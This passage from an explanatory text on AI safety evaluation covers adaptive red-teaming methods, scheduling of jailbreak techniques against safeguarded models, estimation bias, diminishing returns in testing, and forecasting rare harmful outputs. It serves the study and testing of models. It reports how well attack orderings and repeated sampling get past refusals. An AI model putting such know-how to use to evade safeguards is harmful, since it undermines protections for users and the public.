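Uesato and colleagues point out that if a tester knew the failure probability of every starting condition, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the worst one repeatedly. But this would not help find a second kind of failure, and their failure predictor was imperfect. They therefore drew a new random batch of conditions each time and ran the one the predictor rated most likely to cause a failure.

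Newer methods build variety into the score. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, tested three AI models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Their search moved objects, lights and the camera in a simulator to make the robot fail. It sorted the resulting scenes into a grid of 10,000 cells, so that scenes that produced similar activity inside the robot's model fell into the same cell. The search then tried to maximise

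score = Σ (highest failure rate found in the cell), summed over all cells

A second failure in the same cell adds nothing unless it is worse than the first. The score therefore has diminishing returns, like coverage.

The researchers compared this variety-seeking search with random changes and with a search that only maximised failures, giving each method 3,200 runs. The failure-maximising search kept returning to a few arrangements that were good at causing failures. On two of the models, it found about as many failure-causing scenes as the variety-seeking search, but they were more alike. On the third model, which was harder to defeat, the variety-seeking search found more. The researchers suggest that unusual scenes led to others that a narrower search would never have reached.

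Varied failures can also be more useful for fixing a model. The researchers retrained each model on its own successful attempts in the difficult scenes, then tested it on ordinary tasks and on scenes from all three methods. One model's average success rate rose from 61% to 65% using scenes from the failure-maximising search, and to 79% using the varied scenes. For another model the difference was small, at 79% and 81%.

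The grid has the same weakness as a list of behaviours, because what counts as new depends on how the evaluator divides it. Zhao and colleagues used only two dimensions, which captured about half of the variation in the model's activity, so two very different failures could share a cell. Researchers also use variety-seeking searches on language models. For example, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three methods, using 1,000 scored responses for each.

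### When past results no longer apply

A company that tests a series of similar models can start from old results. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) measured how well this works with 30 existing methods for getting models to comply with harmful requests. The tester could try up to five methods per request, and the study counted how often at least one succeeded.

On GPT-5.2, trying the methods in order of past success worked for 77% of requests. When the researchers put an additional safeguard around the model, the same order worked for only 19%. The safeguard changed which methods were effective, and the method with the best past record was no longer among the top ten.

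Thompson sampling, which started from the old record and updated it after each request, raised the figure to 25%. Asking a language model to rank the methods for each request gave 28%, and combining its ranking with feedback from earlier requests gave 35%. Even the best result was far below 77%, so much of the fall was probably due to the safeguard working rather than to the outdated ranking.

Feedback helped more when there was no past record. On GPT-5.2 without the additional safeguard, trying methods in random order worked for 19% of requests, compared with 64% for Thompson sampling. But when the old ranking was still right, exploring lowered the success rate. On another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the top-ranked method worked on the first try for 92% of requests, compared with 86% for Thompson sampling.

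The success rate of Thompson sampling also depended on the order of the requests, varying by 2 to 8 percentage points across five different orders, depending on the model and safeguard. Two evaluators using the same adaptive method on the same model can therefore get noticeably different results, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

### Failure rates from adaptive tests

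Failures found by an adaptive plan don't show how often failures happen. In the airline experiment, the same agent failed in about 88% of the adaptive plan's runs and 43% of the uniform plan's.

For a single behaviour, the error tends to go the other way. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that when a plan favours options with high results so far, the average result for each option is too low. In safety testing, the measured failure rate of each behaviour is therefore too low on average.

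The smallest example has three runs. Suppose behaviours A and B each fail half the time. The evaluator runs each of them once, then gives the third run to whichever has the higher observed failure rate, or to A if they tie. The four possible outcomes of the first two runs are equally likely.

| First run of A | First run of B | Third run goes to | Average final estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | A | 75% |
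| Fails | Passes | A | 75% |
| Passes | Passes | A | 25% |
| Passes | Fails | B | 0% |

The last column averages 43.75%, although the true rate is 50%. When A looks worse than it is, it gets another run, which tends to lower the estimate. But when A looks better than it is and B fails, A gets no further run and its estimate stays at zero.

The error can be proportionally larger for rare failures. If A and B each fail 1% of the time, the average estimate for B is 0.51%, about half the true rate. Real plans include many more runs than this. The error shrinks for behaviours that are tested often, but it can persist for those that are rarely tested.

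The standard correction, set out in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026), is to weight each result by the inverse of the probability that the plan would choose that test. For one behaviour, after T runs in total, the estimate is

estimated failure rate = (1/T) Σ Yₜ / eₜ, summed over the runs that tested the behaviour

where Yₜ is 1 if run t failed and 0 if it passed, and eₜ is the probability that the plan would choose the behaviour for that run. If the plan had a 10% chance of choosing it, the result counts ten times, to stand in for the nine times out of ten when the plan would have chosen something else. The chance of inclusion and the weight cancel out on average, so the estimate is unbiased.

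The correction fails if the probability is ever zero. In the three-run example, the plan never gives the third run to one of the two behaviours, and no weight can make up for a run that could not have happened. Evaluators can prevent this with forced exploration, which means choosing a fixed share of the tests at random, regardless of the results so far.

Very small selection probabilities also make estimates unreliable. Suppose a behaviour has a 0.1% chance of selection on each of 1,000 runs. If it is selected once and fails, the weighted estimate of its failure rate is 100%. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) reports that weights became volatile when a two-stage selection process produced tiny probabilities. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, reduce the problem by adjusting the weights so that no single result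 contributes too much to the variance.

Forced exploration works better for estimating the overall failure rate than for estimating the rates of individual behaviours. If an evaluator draws 10% of the runs at random in proportion to real use, each situation's chance of selection is at least a tenth of its share of real use. No result then has a weight above ten in the estimate of the overall rate. Importance sampling uses the same kind of weights to estimate rare failures.

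Software testers face a similar bias when they use programs that generate test inputs and learn from the results. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends borrowing the correction ecologists use when they search most thoroughly where they have already found a species. *STADS* (2018) found that the bias was large early in testing and faded as discoveries became less frequent. Evaluators with small budgets are the most exposed to this bias because they stop early.

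A simpler solution is to separate finding failures from estimating failure rates, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury recommend. The evaluator spends part of the budget on an adaptive search for failures and the rest on a random sample, and calculates failure rates only from the sample. This takes more runs, but the evaluator doesn't need to know the selection probabilities.

Neither reweighting nor forced exploration can show how often a constructed situation occurs in real use. Reweighting requires the probability of each situation, which nobody knows for a strange prompt that a search program generated. The evaluator has to judge whether users would ever type something like it, or look for similar requests in records of real conversations.

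Forced exploration helps when a search settles too early on one weakness, because some runs always go elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search. If each gets half the runs, finding a failure takes at most about twice as many runs as random testing alone, however badly the search performs.

### Behaviours with a few clean runs

An adaptive plan saves money by stopping tests of behaviours that seem safe, often after only a few runs. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that evaluators should regard a scenario dropped this way "only as unexamined", not as verified safe.

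Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failures a short test misses. They ran each of the 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts five times on two small open models, then 150 times in a separate test. With Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no failures in the short test, but 790 of these (16%) produced at least one in the longer test. The corresponding figure for Gemma 3n E4B was 214 of 5,610 prompts (3.8%).

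The overall failure rate hardly changed between the two tests, at 7.50% and 7.54% for Qwen. Five runs of each prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate, but they exposed only about half of the prompts that failed in the longer test. The count of prompts that failed only in the longer test may be somewhat too high, because the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of responses, and one wrong label in 150 runs is enough to count a prompt as failing.

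Forced exploration doesn't solve this problem. If an evaluator reserves 10% of 1,000 runs for random tests of 100 behaviours, each behaviour gets about one extra run, which is far too little to show that it is safe.

Choosing carefully which clean prompts to retest is more efficient. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the five-run results to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning. The 10% of clean prompts it ranked as most risky contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma. Picking the clean prompts most similar to ones that had already failed did nearly as well, finding 24% and 17%.

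Both ways of choosing depend on the model having failed somewhere similar. If a model recognises a whole group of tests and behaves well in all of them, the clean prompts will not resemble any known failure, and an adaptive plan will move runs to other behaviours.

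## Does each further test find less?

An adaptive plan moves runs away from behaviours that have shown no failures, on the assumption that more runs there would find little. Greedy selection depends on a similar assumption, and so does any decision to stop testing because the last few hundred runs found nothing new. People call all of this "diminishing returns", but the phrase can refer to several claims, some much safer to rely on than others: that tests overlap, that repeating a prompt finds less each time, that a new condition matters less when a test already includes several, or that testers run out of things they know how to find.

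### Overlapping tests

Coverage of a fixed list of situations has diminishing returns by definition, because each situation counts only once. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that a given test adds no more coverage later than it would have added earlier. The gains can still rise from one test to the next. If three suites cover 1, 5 and 20 situations with no overlap, an evaluator who runs them in that order will see rising gains. The gains can't rise under greedy selection, because the evaluator always picks the remaining test that adds the most coverage.

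Even then, only the quantity that the evaluator counts has to shrink with each further test. In the earlier example with twelve situations, situation 6 accounted for 100 units of harm and each of the others for 1. A greedy evaluator who counts situations would see this after adding all three suites.

| Suite added | New situations reached | New harm reached |
|---|---|---|
| R | 7 | 7 |
| Q | 3 | 3 |
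| P | 2 | 101 |

The gains in the middle column shrink steadily, so someone watching them might reasonably stop before P. Counting harm instead of coverage would fix the problem in this example, but it wouldn't help with harms that nobody listed. Shrinking coverage gains are therefore a good reason to drop redundant tests, but they aren't evidence that little harm remains.

### Repeating a prompt

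As with random testing, a prompt with elicitation probability p shows the failure within k independent tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that the failure first appears on try k + 1 is p(1 − p)ᵏ, so each further try multiplies it by 1 − p. For p = 5%, the chance is 5% on the first try, 1.8% on the 21st and 0.03% on the 100th.

The result can be very different with many prompts. Suppose an evaluator has a large set of prompts that can all cause a failure, and tries each one k times. The share that have not yet caused a failure is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ over the prompts, where p is a prompt's chance of causing a failure on each try. The table compares a set in which every prompt has p = 5% with one in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second set, the average is 1/(k + 1).

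| Tries per prompt | Uncaught if p = 5% everywhere | Uncaught if p is uniform between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 63% | 10% |
| 99 | 0.6% | 1% |
| 999 | practically none | 0.1% |

Prompts in the second set fail half the time on average, ten times as often as those in the first, yet more of the second set is uncaught after 99 tries. Testing quickly catches the prompts that fail often and leaves those that rarely fail. Prompts still uncaught after 99 tries fail about 1% of the time on average, and those still uncaught after 999 fail about 0.1% of the time. Each tenfold increase in testing leaves about a tenth as many failures uncaught.

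Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that for large k, and under mild conditions, the uncaught share falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ exactly when the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. This is because a prompt is likely to remain uncaught after k tries only if its p is below roughly 1/k, and with that density the share of prompts below 1/k is proportional to (1/k)ᵇ.

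The uniform set has b = 1. A smaller b means that more prompts are near zero, so thorough testing takes far more tries. Cutting the uncaught share to a tenth takes 10 times as many tries if b is 1, 100 times as many if it is 0.5, and 10,000 times as many if it is 0.25.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against records of repeated attempts to solve mathematics problems and to get AI models to comply with harmful requests. For each problem or request, the chance of no success fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The averages across problems or requests mostly followed a power law. The exception was a model that complied with every request within the budget. It had no large group of requests with a near-zero chance of success per attempt, and the share of requests it had not yet complied with fell faster than any power law. Biroli (2026), in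 *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the averages follow a clean power law, because the exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows.

The usual way to estimate b is to fit a line to the uncaught share at several values of k. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the values of p. They treat prompts that never failed as having a p too small to measure, rather than zero. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their method cut the relative error to about a tenth.

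*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that an evaluator who uses the average failure rate in place of the varied probabilities will overestimate the share of failures caught, or at best get it right. It also constructs two sets of failures with the same average, 10%, and the same correlation between tries. In one set, p varies smoothly and is never exactly zero. In the other, about 53% of the failures have p = 19%, and this method of testing can never trigger the rest. The table shows the share caught in each set, next to the estimate from the average alone.

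| Tries per prompt | p varies smoothly | Some failures out of reach | Estimate from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 34% | 41% |
| 100 | 90% | 53% | 99.997% |

After five tries, the two sets look almost the same, and the gains are already shrinking in both. With enough tries, the first would approach 100%, while the second would stay at 53%. An evaluator can't tell which kind of set they have just by looking for prompts that never fail, because a prompt that hasn't failed in a finite number of tries could have a p of zero or a very small one.

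Repeating a prompt therefore has diminishing returns, whatever the mix of prompts, as long as the tries are independent and the method stays the same. That is a good reason to move on to new prompts. In the uniform set, a new prompt has a 50% chance of failing on its first try, compared with 1% for a prompt that has already passed 99 times. But the remaining failures may still matter, because users may try a prompt far more often than any evaluator does.

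### Failures that need two conditions

Some failures appear only when two conditions occur together, so the returns from testing for them can increase. Suppose an evaluator building a simulated office for an agent can add only two complications. The agent deletes a customer's files only if the conversation is long and the disk is nearly full. A rude customer or a vague request causes a minor failure by itself.

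| Complications included | Harm exposed |
|---|---|
| Long conversation | 0 |
| Full disk | 0 |
| Rude customer | 1 |
| Vague request | 1 |
| Rude customer and vague request | 2 |
| Long conversation and full disk | 100 |

The full disk adds nothing to an office with no other complications, but it adds 100 units of harm to an office that already has long conversations. This violates submodularity, which requires a complication to add at least as much to a smaller set as to a larger set that contains it. Greedy selection picks the rude customer and the vague request, which expose 2 units of harm, while the long conversation and the full disk would have exposed 100. Even with a larger budget, it would pass over both as long as any other complication had a small gain of its own.

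The submodularity ratio, which Das and Kempe introduced in *Submodular meets Spectral*, measures how serious this problem is. Take a set L of tests already chosen and a group S of further tests. Add up what each test in S would gain if it were the only one added to L, then divide by what the whole group would gain together. The ratio γ is the lowest value that any choice of L and S can produce:

γ = min { Σ [f(L ∪ {x}) − f(L)] / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)] }, with the sum over the tests x in S

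In the full definition, L is drawn from a given set of tests and S has at most k members. A function is submodular if and only if γ is at least 1 for every choice of that set and of k. In the office example, the long conversation and the full disk each gain 0 separately but gain 100 together, so γ is zero.

Das and Kempe showed that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible value. Their proof concerns choosing variables for a regression, but the same argument works for any measure that starts at zero and never falls as the set grows. Each greedy choice closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap, compared with 1/k in the proof of the 63% guarantee. The guarantee is therefore 63% when γ is 1, 33% when γ is 0.4, 10% when γ is 0.1 and zero when γ is 0. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) extends the ratio to functions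 outside regression and combines it with a second measure, curvature.

Scoring partial failures changes the ratio a lot. Suppose the agent drafts a command to delete files, but doesn't run it, when either the conversation is long or the disk is full. If the evaluator scores each near miss at 20 units, the separate gains from the two conditions add up to 40, and the gain from both together is 100. The pair's ratio rises from zero to 0.4, and greedy selection now takes one of them first. An evaluator who records near misses can therefore find a serious failure that pass-or-fail scores would give no hint of.

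An evaluator usually can't calculate γ in advance, because it depends on what would happen in combinations that nobody has tested. Das and Kempe could measure it in regression because they had all the data. They found it was fairly high, which helps explain why greedy methods often choose variables well. Their result is little evidence of how an AI agent behaves when several things go wrong at once.

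### When one result makes another test more valuable

The same difficulty arises in adaptive testing, where the gain from a test can depend on earlier results. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, give a condition that covers this case. Let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected gain from test e after the results ψ. A measure is adaptive submodular if

Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ includes all the results in ψ and possibly more. In other words, no further result can ever raise the expected gain from a test.

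If this holds and no test has a negative expected gain, an evaluator who always runs the test with the largest expected gain will get, on average, at least 63% of what the best adaptive plan would get. This minimum falls to 39% if the evaluator sometimes picks a test with only half the largest expected gain. It rises to 86% if the evaluator always picks accurately and runs twice as many tests as the best plan.

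Golovin and Krause's example is a network of sensors that may break. An engineer installs one, sees whether it works and then chooses where to put the next. If the sensors break independently, one result never makes another sensor more useful, so the condition holds.

AI failures often come in clusters, which breaks the condition. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model lies about every tool, and otherwise it never lies about tools. Before any testing, a test with the calendar tool is expected to find 0.1 failures. If testers then catch the model lying about its search tool, the calendar test is certain to find a failure. This is a problem for adaptive testing, because much of its appeal is that testers can use one failure to decide where to look for the next.

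Running the calendar test next may still be sensible, but the 63% guarantee no longer applies. Golovin and Krause proved that without adaptive submodularity, no efficient method can guarantee more than a tiny share of the best plan's value in the worst cases, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. Their proof uses a treasure hunt in which several tests have no value themselves, but their combined results show where the only treasure is.

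Changing what counts as a find can restore the condition. In the tool example, the evaluator could count each bad habit once instead of counting every lie. Once the model has lied about its search tool, a second lie adds nothing, so the expected gain from the calendar test falls from 0.1 to zero. Golovin and Krause note that a well-chosen substitute measure sometimes meets the condition when the original does not.

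### How many conditions a failure needs

Software testers handle combinations of conditions by treating each combination as an item to cover. If every pair of conditions is an item, and every test is a complete situation with many conditions at once, coverage is submodular again. The drawback is that the list of items is long, so the method's practicality depends largely on how many conditions must occur together to cause a typical failure.

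In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies.

- Of 109 recalled medical devices with enough information to analyse, 97% had flaws that testing every pair of settings could have revealed. The most complex flaw needed four conditions.
- In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. None needed more than six.
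- In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of two types of bug, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interface.

No failure in any of these studies needed more than six conditions. *Our Research Program*, from NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn works, gives the same limit for thousands of failure reports. Kuhn and colleagues were surprised that failures in finished products needed no rarer combinations than failures in systems still under development. Most faults in the medical devices were simple, although the devices were already in use.

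With a limit of this kind, thorough testing takes far fewer tests. A system with 20 settings and ten values for each has 10²⁰ possible combinations, but each test fixes all 20 settings, so it covers 190 pairs of values at once. Covering every pair takes at least 100 tests, and one program does it with 180. Covering every combination of four values takes around 20,000. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes pairs alone as insufficient for strong assurance and recommends covering combinations of four to six values.

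An evaluator could treat the language, the tools, the length of the conversation and the user's tone as settings in the same way. But an AI model doesn't fail every time it meets settings that can cause a failure. In the set of 180 tests, an average pair of settings appears 1.8 times. If such a pair causes a failure 10% of the time, running the set once has about a 17% chance of showing it. To raise that chance to 95%, the evaluator would have to run the set about 16 times, which is nearly 2,900 test runs.

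The limit of six may also not apply to language models. Kuhn and colleagues warn that covering combinations may work less well when failures depend on sequences of events, and that continuous settings have to be divided into classes first. A long conversation is a sequence of events, and a user's message can vary in far more than 20 ways.

The counts may also be too low for conventional software. A failure entered the data only if someone found it and traced its cause, and failures that need many conditions are the hardest to trace. Of the 342 recalls in the medical-device study, 233 lacked the necessary information. The evidence is a good reason to test pairs as well as single conditions, but it only weakly supports assuming that larger combinations are safe.

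### When the method runs out

A search can also stop finding failures because its method has reached its limit. The best evidence comes from fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate what more machines would have achieved, they rescaled the time stamps, treating 64 minutes on one machine as one minute on 64.

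Twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time. But finding each new bug in a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines by a constant, perhaps two. The formula for repeated prompts explains this if we replace prompts with bugs. If each bug is half as likely to appear on any one input as the one before, doubling the number of inputs finds about one more bug.

When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, the software has some protection against attackers who use the same fuzzer. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google runs its fuzzer on 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes everything it finds. By their estimate, an attacker who ran the same fuzzer on twice as many machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another bug. The estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a different method.

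Progress with a single method can also speed up again. When Böhme and Falk ran a fuzzer on libxml2, a library that reads structured text files, the amount of code the fuzzer reached suddenly began to grow faster. This surprised them, so they let it run for three months and found two distinct phases of growth. An evaluator who stopped during the first phase would have had no sign of the second.

### What new testers find

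In bug bounty programmes, companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on the platform HackerOne. Within one programme, individual researchers quickly ran out of finds. The frequency of a researcher's kth find fell as k^(−1.85), so a tenth find was about a seventieth as common as a first. Across all programmes together, it fell as k^(−1.05), so a tenth find was about an eleventh as common. A researcher who has stopped finding bugs in one company's software can therefore often find more in another's.

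The programmes as a whole showed no such limit as more people joined. The number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.14 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues think this is because each person brings different skills and ways of thinking. It may also be that software with many bugs attracts more researchers, in which case recruiting people to test a well-made product would help less than the exponent suggests.

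After an initial rush, the number of bugs found each week fell roughly as t^(−0.4), so week 64 of a programme would bring a quarter as many as week 2. But part of this decline came from researchers leaving. In the simpler of Maillart and colleagues' statistical models, each new programme that opened in a month was associated with about one fewer report that month at each existing programme. The programmes also paid more, on average, for bugs found later. Those bugs may have been more serious, or managers may have raised the rewards to keep researchers interested.

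Even a steadily falling rate of discovery doesn't mean that the total will level off. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the number of bugs found per week as

R = C × t^(−α)

where C is the initial rate and α is how quickly it falls. If α is above 1, the total approaches a limit. If α is 1 or less, the total keeps growing for as long as there are bugs to find. Ninety more weeks of searching after week 10 can therefore be worth very little or a great deal.

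| α | What it resembles | Bugs found in weeks 10 to 100, compared with weeks 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A simple fuzzer | A tenth as many |
| 1 | The constant-multiple pattern that Böhme and Falk found | The same number |
| 0.4 | A bug bounty crowd | About four times as many |

Lohn and Jackson put simple fuzzers at 2 to 4 and bounty crowds at about 0.4. These are rough values from a few studies, but the difference is large. In their model, the simple fuzzer finds more bugs at first but almost none after a few months, while the crowd is still finding them after ten years. They conclude that speeding up a search is worthwhile only while its method is inventive enough to keep finding new bugs.

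AI may now be adding new methods of this kind. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each advance in AI exposes bugs that earlier tools couldn't find, and that years of fuzzing, a form of automated testing, didn't find every bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. AISLE is a security vendor with an interest in this conclusion, and it doesn't measure how many more bugs the new tools find. But its argument fits the older evidence that a different tester can find bugs after a familiar one has stopped finding them.

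### What a falling discovery rate justifies

Suppose an automated search of an AI model finds 20 new failures in its first thousand runs, 10 in the second thousand and 4 in the third. The evaluator can expect few in the fourth thousand, unless the search is about to enter a new phase, as happened on libxml2. This decline is a good reason to stop the search and spend the money elsewhere, but a poor reason to release the model, because the counts would fall in much the same way if the search had only reached the limit of what its method can find.

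A different tester can help show which explanation is right. The evaluator could give the fourth batch of a thousand runs to a team of people, or to a program that writes its prompts in another way. If nearly everything they find is already among the 34 known failures, the first search probably missed few failures that either method could find. If most of what they find is new, the first search had stopped finding new failures while others remained. Neither result would be much evidence about failures that depend on a combination of conditions neither tester tried.

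## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Changing testers doesn't help with a failure that is too rare to appear in tests. If an assistant fails in one use out of 100,000, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 test runs will all miss the failure, so an evaluator needs evidence other than a count of failed runs.

### Testing for extreme reliability

Engineers who build flight-control software have had this problem for decades. Some aircraft software must have no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software just meeting this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need 114 years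 on average, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

Extrapolating from the fall in a program's failure rate as engineers fix its bugs may not save the testing time that some engineers hoped it would. Butler and Finelli tried fitting a curve to this fall with data on six programs. In one of them, the failure rate per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% over six versions, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because testing reveals a bug only when it causes a failure, and that bug would hardly ever cause one.

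Butler and Finelli objected more generally to extrapolation, because experiments can check a statistical model only at failure rates high enough to observe. The model may be accurate at those rates and wrong at rates a million times lower, and no feasible experiment would reveal the error.

AI evaluators usually have an easier task, because nobody requires a chatbot to be as reliable as flight software, which handles about ten inputs a second and so must fail on fewer than three inputs in 10¹⁵. By the rule of three, putting a ceiling of one in a million on the failure rate takes three million runs without a failure. If a short question cost a tenth of a cent to ask and grade, those runs would cost $3,000, and a ceiling of one in a billion would cost $3 million. Agent tasks at $1.84 a run would cost 1,840 times as much.

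In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited a paper they had written in the same period as Butler and Finelli's. They argued that there is no fixed limit to the reliability that testing can establish, since it depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers now allow much longer tests of ordinary software too, but then the main doubt is whether the testing equipment is right, including the part that decides whether each answer is correct (in AI testing, the grader).

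### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A model that passes a test may still have come close to failing it. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 5% will usually pass a single run but is far more dangerous than one with a probability of 0.001%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict failures among many more prompts than they test. Anthropic's summary of the same title compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down.

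1. Draw test prompts at random from the same source as the prompts the model will meet in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each one.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. Among 1,000 prompts, the highest score marks the top 0.1% and the tenth highest marks the top 1%.
5. Fit a straight line to these ten points, with the score on one axis and ln n on the other, where a score marks the top 1/n of prompts.
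6. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel pattern, the share of prompts above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises, which makes the score a linear function of ln n. Jones and colleagues argue for this pattern by analogy with how models improve during training, but they don't prove that prompts must follow it.

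Suppose p is at least 1% for the top 1% of prompts and at least 5% for the top 0.1%. Then −ln p is 4.61 at the first threshold and 3.00 at the second, or 0.65 times as much. On a straight line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, so it is 1.95 at the threshold for the top 0.01% and 1.27 for the top 0.001%. These values correspond to p = 14% and p = 28%. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore have about a 28% chance of causing the failure, compared with 5% for the worst of the 1,000 tested.

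This forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. In the next table, the top 1% of prompts always starts at p = 1%, but the starting point of the top 0.1% varies. In a test of 1,000 prompts, that second starting point is the score of a single prompt.

| Top 0.1% starts at | Forecast for the top 0.001% | Forecast for the top one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 13% | 50% |
| 5% | 28% | 80% |
| 8% | 47% | 93% |

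The same line can also predict what share of prompts have an elicitation probability above some threshold, or the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. This chance can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to cause a failure. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, it is 63%.

### How far off the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecast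 for the worst one.

The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, but for a company deciding whether to release a model, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate.

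The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for the baseline. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Most of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and in absolute terms the average error was less than two percentage points in every setting.

More test prompts made the method much more accurate. With 100 prompts and a forecast for 10,000, it did no better than the baseline, and both were wrong by a factor of more than 100. With 1,000 prompts, its average error fell to a factor of about 19, while the baseline's error hardly changed. An evaluator with only 100 prompts has to fit the line through the top tenth of them, which may not be extreme enough for the Gumbel pattern to hold.

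Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a threshold were off by a factor of about six on average. The baseline was off by a factor of several thousand, because a modest underestimate of the worst prompts leads to a much larger underestimate of how many cross the threshold. An error of a factor of six is small enough for the forecasts to help divide a budget, since Neyman allocation works fairly well when the evaluator knows each failure rate to within a factor of ten.

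In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would give one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, instead of generating replies. This takes little compute and needs no grader, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller test, they ran 10,000 prompts at least 100 times each on Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked the replies for a keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt's probability of eliciting the keyword would exceed 50%. This test took at least a million replies, so the method saves little money unless evaluators can estimate elicitation probabilities more cheaply.

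### Choosing between two prompt generators

Forecasts can also help an evaluator decide how to spend a testing budget. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who wants to find the most dangerous prompt and can use either of two models to write prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better ones, but the researchers assumed it cost 10 to 100 times as much as Claude 3.5 Haiku. If Sonnet cost ten times as much, the tester could buy either 50,000 prompts from Haiku or 5,000 from Sonnet.

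The tester tries 100 to 1,000 prompts from each of the two prompt generators, fits a line to each set, and compares the forecasts for the number of prompts the budget would buy. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and sample size, this method picked the better generator 63% of the time. Always picking the generator that was better in most combinations would have been right 54% of the time. When the worst prompts from the two generators differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

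So the method is fairly reliable when the choice matters, and less so when the options are close and a mistake makes little difference. It may also favour the cheaper generator, because the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated beyond the test prompts. The cheaper generator can write more prompts for the same money, so its forecast always has to extrapolate further.

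### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Estimating elicitation probabilities matters even for a fixed list of prompts, because trying each prompt repeatedly can change how models compare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models. They compared each model's single most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

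| Model | Requests that failed when asked once | Requests that failed at least once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

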